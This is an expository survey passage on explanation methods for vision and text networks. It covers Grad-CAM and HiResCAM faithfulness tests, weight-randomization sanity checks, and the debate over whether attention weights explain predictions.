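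Two networks that compute the same function can also get different maps at corresponding layers. Suppose a network has one channel with activations $(2, 4)$ before global average pooling, and a weight of 1. The score is 3 and the unrectified Grad-CAM map is $(1, 2)$. Swapping the two positions just before the pooling leaves the average unchanged for every image, so the network computes the same function, but the map computed after the swap is $(2, 1)$. Ordinary convolutional networks contain no such step, but their filters do move information to neighbouring positions. Even the guarantee for HiResCAM concerns positions in the last feature maps, and each of those positions depends on a wide region of the image.

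*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument against CAM. Pooling and the final linear layer can be swapped without changing the logits, so one can think of the network as computing a CAM map for each class and averaging it to get that class's logit. Adding the same constant to every entry of every class's map is a case of the logit shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, so the probabilities stay the same, but the heat map changes. For example, the map $(2, 4)$ is displayed as $(0.5, 1)$ after dividing by its largest value. Adding 2 to every entry changes the display to $(0.67, 1)$, and subtracting 3 changes it to $(0, 1)$, with the negative entry set to 0.

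These networks have different logits, but the problem also occurs when the logits are the same. One network can add the constant 2 to its class maps before pooling, while another adds it as a bias after pooling. Their logits are equal for every image, but CAM gives $(4, 6)$ for the first network and $(2, 4)$ for the second. Thus CAM violates implementation invariance for logits as well as for probabilities. Min-max rescaling hides the difference by turning both maps into $(0, 1)$, but it also assigns zero to the lowest position even if that position contributes to the score.

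Kim and colleagues also object that CAM violates sensitivity and completeness, but their objections concern the rescaled map and its relation to the probability. The unscaled map, divided by the number of positions, sums to the logit minus the bias.

Their alternative, class activation latent mapping (CALM), changes the network instead of the explanation. The network outputs a joint probability for each class and each position of the decisive cue, and the sum over positions is the probability of the class. The attribution map is this set of joint probabilities, so it is complete by construction. The maps are also additive over classes, so adding the maps of several dog breeds gives the map for "some kind of dog". However, the network needs special training and loses some classification accuracy.

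Kim and colleagues state that CALM also satisfies implementation invariance. This is true only if the joint probabilities count as part of the function. If the function is just the class probabilities, swapping two positions in the joint output changes the map without changing any class probability, as it does for CAM.

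## Tests of whether Grad-CAM marks what the network uses

The hand-made head in the previous section shows that Grad-CAM can give a high value to a position that has no effect on the score. Several groups have looked for the same error in full networks.

### A region that cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that the error already occurs in networks with random weights. Their network passes a grayscale image through one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. A single linear layer then computes the score. They set this layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled feature maps, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the score, apart from a thin strip at the boundary. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent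 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. With more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value at position $p$ over all random draws satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(L_p)\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}}\, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \|m_p\|$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of a feature map before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $m_p$ is the image patch that the filters cover at position $p$. The norm $\|m_p\|$ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values. The right-hand side is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half.

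The proof relies on rectification. Each channel's weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to a sum of the linear layer's weights, so it is normal with mean zero and independent of the filters. For any given filters, the aggregate $L_p = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p$ is therefore also normal with mean zero, and rectifying it makes its average positive. The number 20 comes only from a rough bound (Chebyshev's inequality) on how small the activations can be, and the average is positive for any number of filters.

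Unrectified Grad-CAM averages zero over the random draws, but at a lower-half position where at least one filter responds, its value is positive in half of the draws and negative in the other half, when it should be zero in all of them. The proof also shows that the average rectified value is exactly proportional to $\|m_p\|$, with the same factor in both halves of the image. The average Grad-CAM map over random networks therefore shows how bright each patch is, whether or not the score depends on that patch.

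The theorem concerns heads with separate weights for separate positions, as in VGG16. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer by noting that most networks since ResNet end in one. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, and Grad-CAM then coincides with HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer.

One experiment tested whether the error survives training, using a modified VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network lacks the last pooling step, which leaves a grid of 14 × 14 positions, and all the weights from the lower nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer are fixed at zero. Convolutions carry information between neighbouring rows, so many pixels in the lower part of the image still influence the upper five rows, which remain connected. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image,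 cannot affect the score at all, and this region is called the blind zone.

The masked network chose the correct class for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. The paper suggests that the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the blind zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results. Their measure of error is the share of the map's norm that lies in the blind zone:

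$$\mu = \frac{\|\text{map in the blind zone}\|}{\|\text{whole map}\|}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squares. A map with the same value everywhere gets $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$. The table shows $100\mu$, averaged over the images.

| Method | What weights each feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | The score after masking the image with that feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
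| AblationCAM | The drop in score after removing that feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | The average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | The positive gradients times their factors | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | A weight chosen to maximize the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Uniform map | – | 49.1 | 49.1 |
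| EigenCAM | The main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM's $\mu$ is 0.227, a little under half that of a uniform map. Because $\mu$ is a ratio of norms, this means that about 5% of the map's sum of squares lies in the blind zone, compared with 24% for a uniform map. Grad-CAM therefore places most of its weight outside the blind zone, but any positive value inside it is an error, which a reader would take as evidence that the network used the second animal. The error varies from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX.

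ScoreCAM and AblationCAM do not use gradients, yet they do about as badly as Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight, so the weight cannot be zero in the blind rows and non-zero elsewhere.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM gets 0 here because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the head has no connections. For networks that end in one fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin guarantee more, as the previous section mentioned, and the proof is short. In such a network the score is

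$$y = b + \sum_p \sum_k w^k_p A^k_p$$

and the gradient at each position is the weight there, $G^k_p = w^k_p$. The HiResCAM value at $p$ is therefore $\sum_k w^k_p A^k_p$, which is exactly what position $p$ adds to the score.

This proof does not cover the masked VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. The zeros still follow from the zero gradients, but the sizes of the other values need not match contributions to the score.

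HiResCAM can also leave too much of the image blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that HiResCAM's enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although the blind zone covers only 24%. The pixels in between can affect the score through the rows above them, and HiResCAM assigns their effect to those higher rows. The measure $\mu$ does not penalize this, because it counts only marks inside the blind zone.

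Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, so that the two methods would not give the same map. For each class, they measured the average distance between a method's map and the positions' actual contributions to the score. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 to 2.80 on the DenseNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by definition, because its map consists of those contributions. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM, and only the proof establishes that HiResCAM is right.

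They also showed crowd workers unlabelled Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side. The 42 workers gave 3,750 judgments on 250 image-class pairs. They more often chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object for 18 of the 20 classes, and as smoother or rounder for all 20. For sofas, 80% of judgments favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

Grad-CAM also overlapped the object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM, although it explains these networks' scores less accurately. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area a map and an outline share divided by the total area they cover. It was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet.

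Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to test an explanation. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. They conclude that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of network. That goes too far, since a method can also be tested without a proof on a network with a blind zone, which a correct map must leave unmarked. But such a test can only catch errors in networks built for it, whereas their proof covers every network that ends in one fully connected layer.

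### Randomizing the weights

The most common check of an explanation method does not require knowing the correct explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the explanations before and after. If the explanations are nearly the same, the method cannot be showing what the network has learned. In the main version of this parameter-randomization test, they randomized one block at a time from the output to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared the explanations with those for networks trained on the true labels.

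Adebayo and colleagues report that the input gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail because their maps hardly change when all the weights are random. Those maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after many blocks of the network had been randomized. The signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero, but the maps of absolute values still looked similar.

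Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut either. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the local averages, variances and covariance of two images. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 were among those that changed least, along with those of the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that enlarged Grad-CAM maps are very smooth. SSIM includes small constants to prevent division by zero, and when local variance is low, these constants push the result towards 1.

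Passing the check shows that a method's output depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. In the theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the Grad-CAM map changes with each new draw of weights, yet it marks the half of the image that the network cannot use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

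A large change in the map after randomization is not good evidence of faithfulness either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can score very well on these checks by returning random noise, because two independent noise maps have no covariance and so a very low SSIM. Input gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods that is unrelated to faithfulness.

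Binder and colleagues show that a faithful explanation should change only partly when the top layers are randomized. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output of any layers on top of them, so the pixel's attribution should be zero before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is about 3% under Binder and colleagues' formula.

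Their third argument depends on linearity. A ResNet has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. If the layers above are approximately linear, the score is the sum of a part that depends on the randomized weights $\theta$ and a part that does not:

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

A method that is linear in the model then explains $\hat f$ by the sum of its explanations of $A$ and $B$, and randomization doesn't change the explanation of $B$. In a ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their earlier values, and the explanations barely changed. A method's explanations could change more only if it left out $B$ or added noise.

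Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomization test. One version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes layers starting from the input, so that no trained layers remain below the randomized ones. Gradient methods scored worse on this version, as expected if noise had raised their earlier scores. But the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this noise explains a small part of the differences.

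Their other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the distribution of attribution values, which is high when the values are spread over many levels, and reports the relative rise after randomizing the whole network:

$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original explanation and $\hat e$ the one for the random network. A positive value counts as a pass. This suits methods whose maps turn into noise, but it seems a poor fit for Grad-CAM. If all the aggregates of the random network are negative, rectification produces a blank map with zero entropy. The map has then lost everything it showed, and the method fails.

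The original test remains in use. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for classifying plant diseases, reports that randomizing the network's head and final stage made the Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform. Randomizing the final stage also changes the feature maps it outputs, so this result does not show whether Grad-CAM weighted the trained feature maps correctly.

### Tests against objects and tumours

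A stricter test needs images whose relevant pixels are known in advance, like the planted triggers in the benchmark from the first section. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy picture-book backgrounds. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. The four networks they trained reached about 99% accuracy. They treated the pixels of the shape as the correct explanation.

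This rules out the background as a clue, but it does not show that the network uses the whole shape. A network might recognize a square from one corner, and a map that correctly marked only that corner would lose points. Domeniconi and colleagues used their images mainly to evaluate measures of explanation quality, using variants such as Grad-CAM++ and ShapleyCAM rather than plain Grad-CAM. Average Drop, a common measure of how much confidence a network loses when only the marked regions remain, agreed least with the known answers.

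Grad-CAM has to be adapted for transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token. The usual adaptation arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each entry of their vectors as a channel. The head of a standard ViT reads only an extra class token, so the patch tokens from the last layer do not affect the score. Their gradients are zero, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are both blank there. Users therefore apply these methods at an earlier point in the network, where attention has already mixed information between patches.

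*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM" for a transformer may have computed different things.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. They measured how often a map's highest point lay in the rectangle around the object (the pointing game) and what fraction of the map's total lay inside the exact outline (the energy share). The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

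| Network | Type | Pointing game | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention over a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a grid | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 |
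| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | – | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The pointing game is easy because the rectangles are so large and central that a random point falls inside them 61% of the time. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest point was always inside the rectangle, but only about half of the map's total value lay on the object. No gradient or CAM method raised this fraction, called the energy share, above 0.60 on any network.

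Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, a form of attention that has no softmax and takes less computation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to every position in these networks drawing on the whole image, which spreads the activations more evenly over the grid. That cannot be the whole explanation, since every position in ViT-B/16 also draws on the whole image and Grad-CAM did well there. The networks also differ in size, and the study does not separate the effect of size from the effect of architecture.

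These scores measure whether Grad-CAM finds the object, not whether it marks what the network used. The same ambiguity arises in medical imaging, where *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports networks that classify scans accurately but whose Grad-CAM maps match the annotated tumours poorly. The paper notes that this mismatch does not establish whether tissue outside the tumour contributed to the predictions. Grad-CAM may instead have marked the wrong place.

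If the network ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM can help to show whether the network uses the region that Grad-CAM marks. Draelos and Carin tested a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, the Grad-CAM maps marked the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network relied on the wrong organ. The HiResCAM maps for the same network and scans marked the lungs.

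Explanation regularization tries to improve poor maps by training the network so that its heat maps fall on the annotated region. With Grad-CAM, this training can change the map without changing what the head uses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned networks to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable. After regularization, a map that fits the tumour better may mean that the network now relies on the tumour, or only that its feature maps have changed.

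## Attention weights read as explanations

Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of a score, so its map depends on which score is being explained, whereas an attention map does not. People still often display attention weights directly as a heat map to show which words or image patches mattered, because the network already computes them.

### What the weights depend on

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the attention head compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_t$ of every token $t$, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

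$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_u \exp(a_u)}, \qquad a_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the attention scores $a_t$ from growing with $d$. Two tokens with attention scores of 2.2 and 0 get weights of about 0.9 and 0.1.

The weights depend only on the queries and keys. The value vectors $v_t$ enter the computation afterwards, and the formula for the weights does not include the later layers or the class being explained. Training adjusts all the matrices together, so a network may learn to give large weights to tokens with useful values, but the formula does not guarantee this.

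For a fixed input, the attention weights are the same for every output score. Some networks compute the query from a question about a text, so a different question gives different weights, but the question is part of the input.

### One map for every score

Attention maps are not linear in the head, the part of the network that turns the layer's output into the score. When the input and the layer are fixed, as for Grad-CAM, the attention map is the same list of weights $\alpha$ for the heads $g$, $2g$ and $-g$, whereas a linear method would give $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. A linear method would also give zero for the head that always outputs zero, but the attention weights for that head still sum to one.

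Attention weights are further from being linear in the class score than standard Grad-CAM, whose rectified map still doubles when the score doubles. The attention map is the same for "husky" and "wolf", so subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere, however much the two class scores differ.

Any explanation computed only from attention weights is the same for every output head. This remains true if we average the weights over attention heads, subtract their mean, or multiply the weights of successive layers, as attention rollout does. The only linear rule with this property gives zero to every token. Some methods make the explanation depend on the output score by multiplying the weights by gradients of that score.

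The other three properties fail as well:

- The weights sum to one, while the change in score that completeness asks for can be 12 or $-3$.
- A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every token gets a positive weight, even in a network whose head ignores the attention layer. This violates sensitivity.
- Suppose one attention head has weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, and we add a second with weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ whose value vectors are all zero. The network computes the same function as before, but the average map changes from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. This violates implementation invariance.

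Attention weights describe exactly how one attention head mixes the vectors it receives, but they are not enough to explain a model's score. They are useful for studying what the head does, for example whether it draws on the subject of a sentence when it updates the verb.

### A small weight that carries the whole output

Suppose the head is linear, and let $c_t$ be the number it computes from the value vector of token $t$. The score is then $\sum_t \alpha_t c_t$. With weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ and value contributions $(0, 5)$, it is

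$$0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot 5 = 0.5$$

The whole output comes from the second token, but the map gives the first token nine times as much weight. If the second contribution were $-5$, the score would be $-0.5$ and the map would look the same.

The first token contributes nothing to the score directly, but it lowers the score by taking weight that would otherwise go to the second token. If we delete it and rescale the remaining weight to 1, the score rises from 0.5 to 5.

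Shapley values capture both effects. Suppose the two tokens have attention scores of 2.2 and 0, and an absent token is replaced with a neutral one that has an attention score of 0 and contributes 0. The output score is 0.5 when both tokens are present, 2.5 when only the second is present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are therefore $(-1, 1.5)$, which add up to 0.5. The first token lowers the output score despite having nine tenths of the attention, and an attention weight cannot show this because it is never negative.

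### Formulas for a network with one attention layer

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for several explanations of the same small network, so they can be compared term by term. The network, which classifies a text as positive or negative, has one layer with several attention heads and a linear head that reads the output for a special classification token. The score is the average of $\sum_t \alpha_t c_t$ over the attention heads, as in the example above.

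An attention explanation of this network takes the weights for the classification token's query and either averages them over the attention heads or takes the largest. For a single attention head, the gradient of the score $f$ in the vector $e_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ V^\top w + \frac{c_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\, K^\top q \right]$$

where $V$ and $K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $w$ holds the weights of the linear head. With several attention heads, the gradient is the average of such terms. The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing its attention score, which raises $f$ if the token contributes more than the current weighted average and lowers it otherwise.

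Both terms carry the factor $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate to some extent. But the bracket contains the linear head and can be negative. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \big[ c_t + a_t (c_t - f) \big]$$

In the two-token example this is about $(-0.99, 0.5)$. The signs agree with those of the Shapley values.

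To mask parts of a text, LIME replaces random sets of words with a token for unknown words. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues derive the approximate coefficient

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left( \alpha_t c_t - \alpha'_t c'_t \right)$$

again averaged over the attention heads. Here $c'_t$ is the contribution of the unknown token at the same position, and $\alpha'_t$ is its weight when it replaces every word. According to this formula, LIME compares weight times contribution for the word with the same product for its replacement. In their experiments, which included texts with repeated words, the formula matched the output of the LIME software well.

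The formula can still fail. If every token, including the unknown one, contributes 5, the score is 5 whichever words LIME replaces, so every coefficient should be zero. The formula instead gives $7.5\,(\alpha_t - \alpha'_t)$, because it leaves out the weight that moves to or from the other tokens when one token changes. This shift in weight is also why the first token in the two-token example has a Shapley value of $-1$ and not 0.

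On one movie review, the average and maximum attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, while the other methods did not. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive classification.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more than attention weights do, mainly because these methods account for the final linear layer. The network they study has no skip connections and no nonlinear layers after the attention. This favours attention maps, since each weight in a single layer belongs to one word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the weights in deeper layers apply to vectors that already mix several words, although people usually draw them as if they connected the words themselves.

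### Different weights, same output

Even within one layer, the output does not always determine the attention weights. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values 0, 5 and 10, the weights $(0.48, 0.04, 0.48)$ and $(0.02, 0.96, 0.02)$ both give an output of 5. Read as explanations, the first weights imply that the middle token hardly matters and the second that it matters most, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

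Brunner and colleagues prove that for long texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output, so the weights are, in the paper's terms, not identifiable. In BERT, a widely used transformer for text, each attention head works with value vectors of length 64. For each query, the head's output therefore gives at most 64 equations for the weights, and the requirement that they sum to one gives another. If the text has more than 65 tokens, there are more unknown weights than equations. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so one can always move them slightly in a direction that leaves the output, and therefore the input to later layers, unchanged.

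Their remedy, called effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the layer's output:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \text{projection of } \alpha \text{ onto } \{u : \textstyle\sum_t u_t v_t = 0\}$$

Both sets of weights in the three-token example have the effective attention $(0, 0.2, 0.4)$. In the two-token example with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, effective attention is $(0, 0.1)$, which is nonzero only for the token that contributes. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. It depends on the value vectors but not on the later layers, so it is the same for a score and its negative.

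For texts of up to 64 tokens in BERT, the attention weights and the effective attention were identical. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, the two became less correlated as the texts grew longer.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the attention head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. The attention scores for a text form a matrix with one row per query and one column per key. Each score is a product of two vectors of length 64, so the matrix has rank at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each movie review they tested, using reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative they obtained required a score matrix of rank higher than 64, so the attention head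 could not have produced it.

This shows that the weights are more constrained than Brunner and colleagues assumed, though Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider them prone to non-uniqueness. The constraint also applies only to the whole table. Lopardo and colleagues' network uses only the row for the classification token, and a rank-1 table can produce any single row.

To make the weights unique, Bhardwaj and colleagues lengthened the value vectors from 64 to 512 and added the outputs of the attention heads instead of joining them end to end. The weights then remained identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual length, the modified design reached 87.7% accuracy on movie reviews, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design.

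Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, modify effective attention so that the weights sum to one, and claim to prove that the modified weights are never negative. The proof must contain an error, because for the values 0, 5 and 10 and the weights $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, their projection gives about $(0.82, 0.33, -0.15)$. These new weights sum to one and give the same output as the original weights, 0.15, but they are not a probability distribution because one of them is negative.

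Even unique attention weights can fail to explain an output. In the two-token example, $(0.9, 0.1)$ are the only weights that sum to one and give an output of 0.5, yet the token with weight 0.9 contributes nothing to that output.

### The debate of 2019

The statement that attention explains a prediction can mean three things. The weights may be plausible, meaning a person would find them a sensible reason for the prediction. They may be faithful, meaning they reflect what the network computed. Or they may be exclusive, meaning no very different weights would have led to the same prediction. The 2019 dispute was partly about whether a faithful explanation must also be exclusive.

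Most of the experiments used an older design than the transformer, in which a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads the text word by word and keeps a running state. A single attention layer then averages the states for all the words, and a linear layer classifies the average. Many of these networks read the text in both directions, so the state for one word can contain information from the whole text.

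Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for faithful attention weights: the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

For the first condition, they compared the weights with input gradients using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means about 70% of pairs agree. For recurrent networks, the average τ ranged from 0.08, on one class of newsgroup posts, to 0.47, on patient records without diabetes. Leaving out one word at a time gave similar values, from 0.05 to 0.44. For networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation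 with gradients was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

Part of that contrast comes from the test itself. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed the gradients. In a network that processes each word separately, the gradient for a word then contains its attention weight as a factor, so we should expect a high correlation. The word-deletion test does not have this problem, and it showed the same contrast between the two designs.

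A more basic objection is that gradients and word deletion are not ground truth for explaining a network either. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and Neely and colleagues later argued that agreement between methods should not be used as a test unless the correct explanation is known. Still, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other clearly more than either did with attention on almost every dataset.

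For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 on classification tasks. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but they found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights of that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

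Such results were common. The one clear exception was that moving the attention weights usually changed the prediction when a network had recognized diabetes in a patient's record. Jain and Wallace suspect that the predictions in these cases depend on a few words that strongly indicate diabetes.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, explain why shuffling attention weights often changes predictions so little. Attention averages the states for the words in a text, so if all the states were identical, every set of weights would give the same average. In the LSTMs they measured, the states pointed in similar directions. The average cosine between each state and their mean was between 0.43 and 0.77, well above the value for random directions. When they trained LSTMs to produce more varied states, the cosine on movie reviews fell from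 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. They report that shuffling the weights then did change the predictions.

### Replies and stricter tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. They argue that an attention map is one explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false. They also object that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as independent of the network that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

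The first test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts. Since learned attention added little there, the paper dropped these datasets.

They then trained a second network to copy the first network's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for, these had to come from one set of parameters that worked for every text. Such networks exist. On all four remaining datasets, one could move the weights far from the originals and classify as well as before. For example, the score on movie reviews was 0.906 compared with 0.902. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive verdicts are right.)

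In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately, with its attention weights fixed in advance. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, second network's weights |
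|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in patient records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia in patient records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short movie comments (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on every dataset. The second network's weights did worse than equal weights on the movie reviews and short comments. On the patient records they did better than equal weights, matching the LSTM's weights for anemia but doing much worse than them for diabetes. Learned weights therefore mark words that carry information about the label. But the simple model is a different network, so the words that help it need not be the words the LSTM relied on.

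The second network shows that attention maps are not exclusive explanations, since two networks with nearly the same predictions can have very different maps. It does not show that either map misdescribes its own network. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly advise caution to anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction, but do not object to using attention for plausible accounts.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoid the argument over alternative maps by testing only the effect of each weight at the attention layer. They set a weight to zero, rescale the others to sum to one, and check whether the predicted class changes. They applied this test to a network that sorts questions into ten topics by weighting their sentences. In 8.7% of cases, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted topic but zeroing a random one did not. In 1.3%, only zeroing the random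 weight changed it. In 89.6%, neither did, although the texts averaged only about six sentences.

They also removed items in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 networks that mix information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. The gradient here is the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. With a linear classifier, the slope of a logit with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $c_t$, which the weight leaves out. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight often needed slightly fewer removals still.

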